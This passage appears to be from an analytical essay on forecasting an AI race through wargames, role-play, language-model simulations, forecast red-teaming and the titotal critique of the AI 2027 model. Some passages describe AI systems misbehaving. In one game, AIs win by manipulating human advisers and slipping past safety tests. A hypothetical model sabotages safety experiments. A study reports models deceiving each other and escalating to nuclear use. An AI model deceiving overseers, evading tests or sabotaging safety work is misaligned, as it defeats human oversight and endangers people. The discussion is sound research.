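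Other games have covered biological weapons and the economy. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten games with 119 players, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic. The players' highest priority was better systems for detecting outbreaks. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. Players worried that adopting AI quickly to keep up with China would cause unrest at home, while adopting it slowly would mean losing ground abroad, and they found no easy way to avoid both.

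RAND has also published findings from 26 games using five scenarios, and a separate report on 17 games that it ran in Europe or with European scenarios. The two sets seem to overlap, so adding them would count some games more than once. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments in the European exercises had to rely on whatever the AI developer chose to tell them.

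A forecaster can use these games to estimate what experienced people would advise if a particular crisis happened. Every group that plays a scenario gets nearly the same crisis, so the differences between groups come mainly from the players. In Intelligence Rising, they may come from the dice. RAND could learn more by telling a random half of the groups that being first would bring a lasting advantage, then comparing their advice with that of the other groups. This would show whether the belief makes people more aggressive or whether aggressive people tend to hold it.

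### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project, which used tabletop exercises when it wrote AI 2027, runs a longer game about the months before superintelligence. According to a player's account, *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*, a member of the AI 2027 team facilitates, each participant plays someone with influence over AI, and AI improves at the pace that AI 2027 forecast. This game scripts the arrival of new capabilities even more tightly than Intelligence Rising does, where bad luck can delay them.

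A session can last six hours or more. One participant plays the AI systems and draws their goals from a set that includes safe goals, dangerous goals and mixtures of the two. Repeated games can therefore cover more possibilities than a single story.

One person took part in two versions, one that the humans won easily and one that the AIs won easily. In the version the humans won, which was similar to Plan A, a worried and competent American government led an international pause. China accepted the pause because it would otherwise have lost the race, and it couldn't persuade even Brazil to support a counterproposal. In the other version, China had the worried and competent government, and the other players behaved as they expected their real counterparts to. The United States had more computing power and more allies, so China had little to offer a rival that was willing to take the risk.

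This supports the view that a pause depends heavily on the leader's willingness, but two games are weak evidence. If the AIs' goals were dangerous in half of all draws and nothing else affected the result, two games would end differently from each other half the time. The players and their skill also matter, and Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly. The game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to catch up or negotiate.

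The AIs won partly by persuasion. Everyone important had come to rely on AI advisers, which exploited conflicts between the humans. The companies' safety tests missed the danger because they were designed mainly to catch blatantly harmful actions, which this AI avoided. The participant was unsure whether real AIs would be so persuasive. Nobody has tested persuasion at that level, so its effect in the game depended on how convincing the players and the facilitator thought it should be.

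Exercises like this can still reveal easily overlooked consequences. In the same game, missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power, which made Taiwan's chip factories more important. If the world's stock of chips equals 24 months of production, one month's output increases it by about 4 percent. If an attack destroys three-quarters of the stock, the same output increases what remains by about 17 percent. A planner can check this reasoning without accepting the game's other assumptions.

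### Does role-play predict decisions?

In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002), the forecasting researcher Kesten Green compared role-play with game theorists' forecasts and with unaided judgement on six real conflicts with known outcomes, including a nurses' pay dispute and a protest by artists. The 21 game theorists made 99 forecasts, 290 other people made 207 by unaided judgement, and role-plays with 933 participants produced 158. In *Role Thinking* (2011), Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested whether people could get the same benefit by imagining themselves in each side's position, without acting it out. They used nine conflicts and compared 27 postgraduates at a naval college with 103 university students.

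| Method | Study | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 2011 | 28% |
| Unaided judgement | 2002 | 28% |
| Imagining each side's position | 2011 | 31% (naval postgraduates), 33% (students) |
| Game theorists | 2002 | 37% |
| Role-play | 2002 | 64% |
| Role-play | 2011 | 60% |

The role-players were mostly students with no special knowledge of the conflicts, so expertise doesn't explain their success. They probably succeeded because they had to respond to one another. One person would struggle to think through several rounds of demands and refusals, but a group playing the parties works through them without anyone having to predict the whole sequence.

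If that explanation is right, it matters which sides have players. The four teams in Intelligence Rising react to one another, as Green's players did. In RAND's games about China's AGI programme and the attack by AI agents, every player is on the American side and the adversary follows a script. The players may give realistic advice, but they can't show how China would react to it. Predicting China's response by discussing it among American officials is closer to imagining the other side's position, a method that hardly improved on guessing.

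Role-play is likely to be less accurate for an AI race than for the conflicts Green studied. Green's participants forecast one decision in each conflict and chose from a short list, whereas a race involves a long series of decisions with open-ended options. If role-play predicted each decision correctly 60 percent of the time, it would get five independent decisions in a row right only 8 percent of the time. Players in an AI game also have to learn from the facilitator what a new model can do, while the parties to a pay dispute already know roughly what a strike can do. If the facilitator is wrong, players who behave realistically may still reach the wrong decision.

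The 158 role-play forecasts also covered only six conflicts, so they provide much less evidence than forecasts of 158 separate conflicts would. Researchers may tend to choose conflicts with surprising outcomes, which would make unaided judgement look worse than it usually is. These limitations don't cancel out a gap of more than 30 percentage points, but they make its size uncertain for other kinds of conflict.

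Green's method also depended on repetition. He had an average of 26 role-plays for each conflict, with about six people in each. An organiser who runs an AI race game once gets a single result and can't tell whether another group would have done the same. Avin and colleagues told players that about one action in ten should be something they think the real actor has a 10 percent chance of doing. This could make repeated games more informative, because unlikely moves would come up about as often as they should if players followed the instruction accurately. But it would take many games to see the pattern, and each one takes about ten busy people an afternoon.

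### Language models as players

Games are easier to repeat when language models replace the human players. Snow Globe, a system from In-Q-Tel, the non-profit investment firm that the CIA helped set up, can run a whole game this way. Daniel Hogan and Andrea Brennen describe it in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024). Models with assigned characters write their plans in ordinary language, and another model facilitates and describes the results. Humans can take any role. Because players don't have to choose from a list of moves, the format suits races in which nobody knows all the options. But when a model facilitates, the game relies on the model's assumptions about what AI can do instead of the designers', and the model's assumptions are harder to inspect.

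In early experiments, language models tended to escalate. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models play eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic messages to nuclear strikes. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict and often built up their weapons, even in a scenario that began without a conflict, though nuclear strikes were rare.

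In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 games in which three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, faced each other as the leaders of nuclear powers. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and no model ever gave in or withdrew. The models also tried to deceive each other and reasoned about what their opponent believed. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when it had a deadline. A final turn may affect the human players of Intelligence Rising similarly, so organisers should avoid telling human or AI players exactly when the game will end.

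Neither experiment included human players, so we can't tell whether people with the same instructions and options would have behaved differently. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts worked in teams, and the models simulated the same teams. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but they differed significantly on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. When the models simulated the discussion within a team, the simulated members got along implausibly well. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its choices.

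That last result is a serious problem for forecasting an AI race, because the race depends on how much particular leaders fear a catastrophe and how hostile they are to their rivals. A model that plays a pacifist and a sociopath the same way can't show what would happen if one replaced the other. The models in this study are now several generations old. Newer ones may play characters better, but researchers would have to repeat the comparison to find out.

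Human comparison groups are slow to assemble. Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas's *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* records a crisis game that ran for 15 months. Players from government, the military, industry and universities had to decide how to use a new AI tool as tension over Taiwan rose.

Running more games with language models reduces chance error but doesn't correct for differences between the models' behavior and that of human experts. Suppose experts in a certain crisis would attack in half of all games. An estimate from 43 human games would typically be off by about 8 percentage points because of chance. A thousand games with language models would reduce the chance error to 1.6 points. But if the models attack 15 points more often than the experts do, the estimate will still be off by about 15 points, making it about as accurate as an estimate from eleven human games. This comparison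 favors the human games because it assumes that experts behave like the leaders they play.

Repetition is more useful for comparing two versions of a game. Researchers could run 500 games in which the rival is two months behind and 500 in which it is a year behind, then compare how often the leader pauses. If the models are too aggressive by the same amount in both versions, the bias cancels out, as shared errors do in estimates of a deployment delay. But Lamparth and colleagues found that changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' choices, which is a reason for caution. A few games of each version with human players would help show whether people respond to the change as the models do.

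A model's bias can be useful evidence, because governments and companies may ask language models for advice during a real race. Forecasters would then have to account for a model's tendency to escalate. To study this, researchers should test the models that leaders are likely to use, with the instructions leaders would give them, and include human decision-makers, who may ignore the advice.

In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a simulated Arctic crisis in which defence attachés from NATO countries played against an AI model. The model represented a state's goals, its institutions and the points at which it would escalate. The purpose, according to the institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), was to assess whether such an adversary could credibly simulate a state's behaviour. An adversary like this could address the main weakness of RAND's format,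 which is that the other side cannot respond.

A model playing an adversary can seem credible to experts and still predict wrongly, just as people who imagine themselves in an opponent's position may find their own wrong forecasts convincing. A better test would follow Green and compare the model's choices with what the parties did. Famous conflicts are unsuitable because the model's training data may include their outcomes. Researchers would need to use decisions made after the model was trained, such as whether an AI company delayed a release or a government accepted inspections, and they would need enough of them to distinguish skill from luck.

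## Red-teaming forecasts and plans

Red-teaming a forecast means assigning people to look for ways it could be wrong, much as capability red-teamers look for abilities that ordinary tests missed. The reviewers examine the data, the structure of the model, the assumed behaviour of the actors, and the policy conclusion drawn from the forecast.

Suppose a forecaster expects a front-runner with a three-month lead to wait a month before using its new model for research. The three-month estimate may come from a misleading benchmark (data). The forecasting model may leave out the theft of weights (structure). Senior researchers may ignore the order to wait (behaviour). And even if the forecast is right, it may not justify a law that requires every developer to wait (policy). An error in one of these areas doesn't always affect the others, so reviewers should check them separately.

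### A procedure for reviewers

The forecast's owner starts by saving a dated copy that includes the median, the range and any decisions that depend on them. Each reviewer then works alone at first, so the most confident person doesn't steer everyone else.

The reviewers begin with a premortem, a technique associated with the psychologist Gary Klein. They imagine that the forecast has already failed and write down why. For the front-runner, the prompt might be, "It is 2029, and the company never waited. What happened?" One reviewer may write that the rival announced a better model that week. Another may write that staff had been using the new model for months before anyone declared it finished. The group should then repeat the exercise for the opposite error, in which the company waited a year.

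A premortem is good for collecting possible failures but bad for judging how likely they are. In Tetlock's experiments, imagining how a future could come about made it seem more probable. The reviewers should therefore estimate probabilities later, when they can see the whole list.

For each objection, the reviewer identifies the part of the forecast being challenged, proposes a test and predicts how far the forecast will move. Writing the prediction down before the test makes it harder to dismiss an inconvenient error as unimportant afterwards. The forecast's owner tests each correction alone and then all of them together, because corrections can interact.

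The owner also keeps a log. Anyone who changes the forecast must record the reason, and anyone who closes an objection must record how far it moved the forecast, even if it didn't. The log should separate corrected mistakes from new evidence. Otherwise a reader who sees a date move by two years can't tell whether new evidence came in or somebody fixed the code.

### titotal's attack on the superexponential curve

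In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the timeline model behind AI 2027. The AI Futures Project published its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* about six months later. Together, the critique and the response show in unusual detail what a review can change.

The simpler version of the model extended METR's time horizon until it reached the level of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland gave a 45 percent chance that the horizon would grow exponentially and another 45 percent that it would grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the last (a doubling difficulty growth factor, *r*, of 0.9). The horizon then becomes infinite after *T*/(1 − *r*) months, where *T* is the length of the first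 doubling. With the model's typical 4.5 months, that is 45 months. Starting from 15 minutes, the horizon after *t* months is

H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^−6.6

The simulation started in April 2025, so this curve reaches infinity around January 2029, even without counting any help that AI gives to AI research.

titotal objected that the date hardly depends on how capable AI is today. Here is how long each curve takes to reach ten years of work (20,000 hours), which was Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder:

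| Starting horizon | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

Lowering the AI's starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion, delays the superexponential forecast by only eight months. The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the speed of doubling depends on what AI can already do. On the same curve extended backwards, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes would take about 160 years.

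That answers the objection to the curve's shape, but the model still depends on two uncertain numbers. The forecasters' 80 percent range for the first doubling was 2.5 to 9 months, which puts the date of an infinite horizon between May 2027 and October 2032. They originally fixed *r* at 0.9 with no uncertainty range, although lowering it to 0.85 would shorten the time to an infinite horizon from 45 months to 30.

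titotal also objected that the model fitted the past badly. Running it backwards implied that AI had made research go at about 0.6 times its normal speed in 2022, as if the tools of the time had been slowing everyone down. The cause was a bug. The model assumed that AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast when a superhuman coder arrived. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of those numbers, 3.1. Lifland had meant to apply the mean to the excess over 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.9. The published model therefore gave AI far too much credit for speeding up research in the years before full automation.

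This objection was entirely correct. Fixing the bug pushed the median forecast nine months further out. It also made the superexponential curve fit past horizons better and the exponential curve fit them worse. But the AI Futures Project admits that the good fit was partly luck, since nobody had checked it before publication.

### Was the superexponential curve justified?

To show how little METR's 11 data points constrained forecasts, titotal drew two curves that fitted them about equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite time horizon and the other only a few months. The AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique and concluded that the choice of curve had to rest on theory. It argued that sufficiently advanced AI would have an infinite horizon, and that later doublings of the horizon should be easier because skills such as planning and correcting mistakes help with all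 long tasks.

Lifland tested his intuition by estimating how hard various doublings would be before working out what his answers implied for the curve. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks implied an *r* of about 0.93, while comparing weeks with years implied 0.7. No single value can match both, and the new model used a median of 0.92. Lifland told Filan on the podcast AXRP that he now gives superexponential growth, the critique's main target, a weight of about 90 percent, twice what it had before the review. He acknowledged that the shape of that growth is very hard to set.

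The infinite-horizon argument supports faster-than-exponential growth at some point, if AI can reach an infinite horizon with finite computing power and algorithmic progress. It gives little indication of when the acceleration starts, which a forecast for the next few years needs to estimate. A physicist commenting on the rebuilt model told the AI Futures Project that he still wanted to call such curves "unphysical".

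Later measurements don't settle it either. Starting from 15 minutes in April 2025, the superexponential curve gives 2.4 hours by May 2026, and METR's old seven-month doubling time gives 54 minutes. In Todd's comparison, the longest horizon METR had measured by then was 3.1 hours. Progress was faster than either curve predicted, but an ordinary exponential that doubles every 3.6 months would fit the result just as well. As titotal argued, the original case for the curve was weak, but anyone who therefore expected slow progress was wrong.

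A log of the smaller objections might look like this:

| Objection | Target | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The starting horizon has no uncertainty | Data | Plausible, but would hardly affect the result |
| Dates for beating a research benchmark came from judgement, not from the fitted curve shown beside them | Data | Explanation clarified, benchmark dropped from the next model |
| A shrinking delay before public release is evidence against superexponential growth, not for it | Structure | Argument withdrawn |
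| The model has too many parameters for so few data points | Structure | Rejected, because forecasters would otherwise adjust for the missing factors by hand |
| The graph shared with the public didn't come from the model | Presentation | Accepted, with an apology and a new graph |

Reviewers make mistakes too. titotal wrote that the write-up had left out one parameter, then withdrew the claim when the forecasters pointed to it.

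The AI Futures Project paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each. After the project addressed all the problems they found and made some small improvements of its own, its median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The forecasters had at first replied that the critique wouldn't move their median significantly, and later edited the comment to say that it might. Forecasters therefore have good reason to write down the effect they expect from a critique and then rerun the model before replying.

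The next model starts its simulations in 2012, so anyone can compare its early results with what happened. It also corrects the earlier assumption that software improvements don't get harder to find. Even a careful review can miss one of a model's largest errors. The AI Futures Project doesn't list that assumption among the mistakes titotal pointed out, though it mattered at least as much as some of them.

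### From a bad model to a decision

titotal's broadest claim was about policy: people shouldn't base life decisions on a model without strong theoretical or empirical support, and should prefer plans that survive extreme uncertainty. Lifland answered with the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school. If AGI might make the degree worthless before it pays off, enrolling and not enrolling both depend on some view of when AGI will arrive, and refusing to state a number only hides that view.

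*the practical value of flawed models* accepts the technical criticism but finds titotal too confident about this practical conclusion. That seems right, because showing that a forecast of 2027 has weak support doesn't show that 2027 is unlikely. titotal drew six possible curves to illustrate the uncertainty, without endorsing any of them, and five of the six reached a superhuman coder within about ten years. A plan robust to that range has to work whether the superhuman coder arrives in 2027 or 2035. The two sides agree more than their tone suggests, since the AI Futures Project also recommends robust plans. They disagree about how much weight a planner should give to the early dates.

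### Scenario scrutiny

Plans need a different kind of review from models because a plan's weakest point is often how someone reacts to it. The AI Futures Project proposes "scenario scrutiny", which means trying to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, and treating failure to write one as a serious warning. Unlike scenario planning, which explores many possible futures, this method tests one plan.

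The writer keeps asking what happens next, which can expose gaps in a plan. A call for "democratic" development of AGI may contain no actual steps. A plan to retrain workers may send them into jobs that AGI can also do. A plan to beat China may not specify what the winner should do with a one-year lead. The writer also asks whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor is doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If an actor in the story passes up an obvious advantage, the writer has to explain why.

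Suppose the leading developer is three months ahead and pauses alone for two months to test its new model before using it for research. In the sixth week, testers find that the model sabotages safety experiments, and fixing it takes another two months. By then a rival has an equally capable model with the same flaw and is already using it to build the next one. The pause has changed which company first uses a model with this flaw, but it hasn't stopped such a model from being used.

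The writer could rescue the policy by having the front-runner tell the rival about the flaw and how to detect it. The rival doesn't want a saboteur in its own laboratory, so it has a reason to run the test. But it could also reasonably suspect a trick, because a false warning would slow it down. A third party that both companies trust, such as a government testing institute, could confirm the result. Besides the pause, the plan now includes sharing what the tests find and having someone confirm it, and the institute would need to be ready before the pause begins.

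"What if?" questions test the new version of the plan. For example, what if the flaw takes six months to become apparent, the rival is only one month behind, or investors replace the chief executive in the third week? Each answer either adds something to the plan or identifies a future in which the plan fails.

The story can't show how likely the plan is to work. Suppose that in 20 percent of futures the flaw exists and testers can find it in time, and that the rival acts on the warning in half of those. The pause then helps in 10 percent of futures. Suppose that in another 30 percent, the pause hands the lead to a less careful company and so raises the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points. That adds 6 points to the overall risk. The pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 60 points in the futures where it helps. A writer who tells only the successful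 story will never do this calculation, so the reviewers should also write the story in which the pause backfires.

Failing to write a plausible scenario is also ambiguous evidence about whether it could happen. Lifland told AXRP that the AI 2027 team tried to write an ending in which the world slowed down for longer than two or three months, but couldn't make the politics realistic. Largely the same team later wrote a slowdown lasting years into Plan A, but only by assuming that the American government makes good choices. The earlier failure showed that the political conditions for a longer slowdown were demanding, but not that they were impossible.

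The equilibrium question has a weakness, because leaders sometimes act against their interests. A reader raised this about US trade policy, and someone replying for the AI Futures Project accepted that a plan may depend on a president behaving irrationally if there is a good argument that he will.

Testing the plan in several futures is a partial remedy. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six uncertainties into five scenarios. It leaves out any intervention by the UK government so that officials can add a policy to each scenario and see what changes. A plan that helps in only one of the five may still be worth having, but its supporters should say which scenario they are counting on.

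### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who expect different outcomes design a test together and agree in advance what each result would mean. Each side first describes the other's view until the other side accepts the description. They then look for a question that will resolve soon and on which their forecasts differ widely. Before the answer is known, they agree on how to measure it and who will judge it.

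The size of the gap between the two sides' forecasts matters more than the importance of the topic. If one side gives an event an 80 percent chance and the other gives it 20 percent, an undecided observer who sees it happen should become 80 percent confident in the first side. If the forecasts are 60 and 50 percent, the observer should move only to 55 percent.

The AI Futures Project has had such an exchange with the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. Their *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 points of agreement instead. Both sides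 thought AI could soon match experts on most existing benchmarks yet still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. Both wanted more transparency from developers and thought a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

The agreement made the dispute clearer but wasn't evidence that the shared forecasts were right. According to the essay in Asterisk, both sides also expected that AI would be unable to discover new science independently by early 2029, but it was doing so in mathematics by autumn 2026. Two opposed groups can overlook the same thing, especially if each is trying to sound reasonable to the other.

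### Facts that would separate the two sides

In its reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, the AI Futures Project names recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, as the key disagreement. Kapoor and Narayanan think that progress will run into limits outside the laboratory, because AI has to learn from real use and society restricts risky experiments. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong overall if recursive self-improvement happens. These measurements would help to tell the two views apart:

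| What to measure | Expected if AI 2027's writers are right | Expected if Kapoor and Narayanan are right |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI progress as AI takes over more research | Keeps rising after most tasks are automated | Levels off as other bottlenecks take over |
| Experience AI needs to learn an unfamiliar job | Falls towards human levels or below | Stays high, so learning depends on wide deployment |
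| Important decisions that institutions leave to AI without human checks | Rise quickly once AI is capable | Lag capability by years or decades |
| Accuracy on geopolitical questions | Clearly exceeds that of trained human teams | Stays near that of trained human teams |

The last row comes closest to an answer. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. AI forecasters' strong record on ordinary questions is evidence against this prediction, but refuting it would require a direct comparison with well-equipped teams.

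METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled is less decisive than it looks, because both sides expected some acceleration before full automation. If the speedup rose from twofold to fourfold and then eightfold, that would be hard to reconcile with strong outside limits. AI 2027 would be hard to defend if the speedup stayed at twofold for several years while AI did nearly all the research tasks.

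The two sides cite adoption figures that measure different things. *AI as Normal Technology* cites a study in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The AI Futures Project responds with a survey in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Both figures can be correct, because a doctor who uses ChatGPT may spend only two minutes a day on it, but neither measures how often AI makes an important decision alone.

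Slow adoption by hospitals or courts matters less for an AI race than for the economy. The AI Futures Project points out that AI companies themselves may be the fastest adopters, since few regulations prevent their staff from using the newest model. Kapoor and Narayanan could be right about slow adoption in most industries while a race to automate research continues inside a few companies.

Some proposed tests need more precise wording. According to a comment in *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Without a list of tasks and a required success rate, two people could try the same assistant in December 2026 and disagree about whether it qualifies. Kapoor and colleagues said they were working together on better measurements. Careful work may not be enough,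 since AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter Kapoor and Narayanan now write, warns that each worldview is hard to understand from inside the other.

### Who should review, and whether it helps

Different parts of a forecast need different reviewers. People who build benchmarks can judge the data, and people who have worked in government or run a laboratory can judge whether an actor would behave as the forecast assumes. Checking a model's structure requires someone who will run the code. More than 100 people commented on AI 2027, yet the bug reached the published model. Titotal, who claims no expertise in AI, found its effects by running the model backwards. Asking one person to try to break a particular part may therefore achieve more than asking a hundred people for comments.

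Reviewers should also be independent, which is difficult in a field this small. Kokotajlo and Lifland reviewed the scenarios of the Centre for Future Generations, for example. RAND's review calls for independent institutions. Until they exist, a bounty is a cheap substitute, provided that the forecasters publish their code. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi praises titotal for sharing code too, letting the forecasters check the draft and asking readers to give them time to respond. These habits make a reviewer's mistakes easier to find, though they don't make the reviewer neutral.

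It is harder to show that review makes forecasts more accurate. The corrections to the AI 2027 model reduced its probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 percent to 30. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the two versions would do as follows:

| Outcome by the end of 2027 | Before corrections | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder arrives | 0.20 | 0.49 |
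| It doesn't arrive | 0.30 | 0.09 |

If the forecasters' latest expectation of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 is right, the version with the bug will score better.

A model can have errors that cancel out. Suppose one has five mistakes that each make its date six months too early and five that each make it six months too late, so its date is right. A sceptical reviewer who corrects three of the first kind and none of the second will improve the model but make its forecast 18 months too late. Forecasters should still correct the mistakes, because a model that is right by accident will produce bad results when someone uses it to test a policy. But they should recruit some reviewers who suspect the date is too early and some who suspect it is too late, and run the premortem for both kinds of error.

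Researchers could test whether red-teaming improves forecasts by saving forecasts on many short-term questions before and after a review and comparing the scores. A single forecast can't show this. If review typically changes a question's Brier score by about 0.1 in either direction and improves it by 0.02 on average, researchers would need roughly 200 independent questions to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. In practice they would need more, because forecasts about AI progress tend to be right or wrong together.
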